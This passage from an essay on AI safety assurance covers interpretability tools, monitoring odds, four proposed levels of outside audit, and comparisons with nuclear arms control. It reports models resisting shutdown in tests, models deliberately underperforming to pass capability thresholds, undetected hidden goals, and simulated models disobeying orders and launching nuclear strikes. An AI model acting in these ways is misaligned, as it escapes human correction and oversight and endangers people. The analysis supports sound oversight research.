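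Nanda still wanted researchers to use internal tools. He told Wiblin that finding deceptive models with medium reliability would be "incredibly helpful" alongside other safeguards. He also gave an example in which simpler methods were enough. When some models resisted being shut down, his team read their written reasoning, which suggested that they were confused about which instruction took priority. The resistance disappeared when the researchers told the models that allowing a shutdown mattered more than finishing the task.

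Anthropic also combines internal tools with other evidence. To assess the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, for example, it used them alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing.

A tool can be useful for monitoring even if it is too weak to establish absence. If a model misbehaves ten times, a monitor with an independent 50 percent chance of catching each attempt will almost certainly catch at least one. Claim 5 in the August risk report relies partly on this reasoning. It applies the reasoning to reversible harm, where catching a later attempt is still useful. The reasoning does not apply to an audit that checks only once for a hidden goal, or to a monitor that misses every attempt for the same reason.

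### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think companies should not be the only ones to check claims like Anthropic's. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, they propose four *AI Assurance Levels* for outside audits, to tell readers how much they can rely on an auditor's conclusion.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
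| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safety measures | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Some access to internals; samples of training logs; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
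| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; computing records; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system or the supply of chips |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown weaknesses in encryption |

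The sample conclusion for level 1 is that a three-week evaluation using outside access found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This negative finding is well worded because it states the duration, the access and the ability tested. A conclusion would lapse if its conditions no longer held, for example if the company changed the model or its safeguards.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only level 1 was achievable. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. If investment came soon, they thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027. The outside checks in Anthropic's 2026 documents mostly resemble level 1. For example, METR tested the ability of Mythos 5.1 to do AI research, and AISI ran its own hacking tests. Anthropic went further by sharing internal transcripts with METR, but in a level 2 audit, the auditors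 would also spend months examining how the company works and interviewing its staff.

Very rough estimates put the cost of a level 1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, and the cost of level 3 and 4 audits at several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with the cost of building a leading model, so access and technical readiness are probably bigger obstacles than price.

Brundage and colleagues drew on arms control for level 4 because the auditing profession has no settled definition of "very high assurance". They think an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need that much assurance, since each side would have to assume the other would exploit any gap. A level 3 audit would not satisfy a very suspicious government when the stakes were high. Level 4 therefore includes surprise inspections, several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers, and rewards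 for employees who report unaccounted computing power. Inspectors would also take some chips apart to look for tampering.

At each higher level, the auditor has to trust the company less, but the need to trust the model does not fall by the same amount. Level 2 auditors would use model internals to look for deliberate underperformance, and level 3 calls for extensive interpretability research. But the sample conclusion for level 4 is that a company has complied with agreed limits on training. An honest company could meet that standard while its model had a goal nobody knew about. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the remaining uncertainties, and stricter inspection of the company would not remove those weaknesses.

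### Inspecting the company or the model

This distinction explains much of the disagreement about whether arms control is a useful example for AI. Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, governments could make AI treaties about as easy to verify as nuclear ones. These treaties would set rules for large training runs, and inspectors would check compliance through mechanisms built into AI chips. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. Baker also advised governments to start with an incomplete system, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

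In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors could rely on objective physical measurements. Russia had two missiles that looked identical from the outside, and a treaty with the United States banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement can reveal whether an AI model will do something catastrophic, and that interpretability does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

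Model auditors do lack such an instrument, but a physical measurement does not guarantee a useful negative finding. The quantity of plutonium at Rokkasho was well defined, but the accounts had only a 6 percent chance of revealing the loss of 8 kg. The neutron detector worked because the two missiles gave measurably different readings. Auditors can look for such a difference between models with and without a planted goal, but they have no confirmed example of a hidden goal that arose naturally to measure.

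Fujimoto and Benz largely agree with Baker about computing power. They call it quantifiable and verifiable and recommend that countries monitor its use in military AI. They differ from Baker mainly over who might deceive the inspectors. Baker considers deception by a government or a company, which knows what it has done. Fujimoto and Benz imagine two countries that sign an agreement and then use AI models to help make military decisions. One of the models might deceive its own government and attack against orders. Inspectors could question that government's officials and search its data centres without learning anything, because the officials would not know about the deception.

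Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. The scenarios were artificial and most of the models are now old, so the simulations are weak evidence of what a current military system would do. They do show that a country's compliance doesn't guarantee its model's compliance.

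Counting chips cannot answer the question about the model, and Baker does not claim it can. But one treaty rule that Baker gives as an example depends on the answer. The rule would require developers to stop training a large model if its hacking ability reached a set level on an objective test. Even if inspectors could confirm that the developer ran the test honestly, a model that deliberately underperformed would pass.
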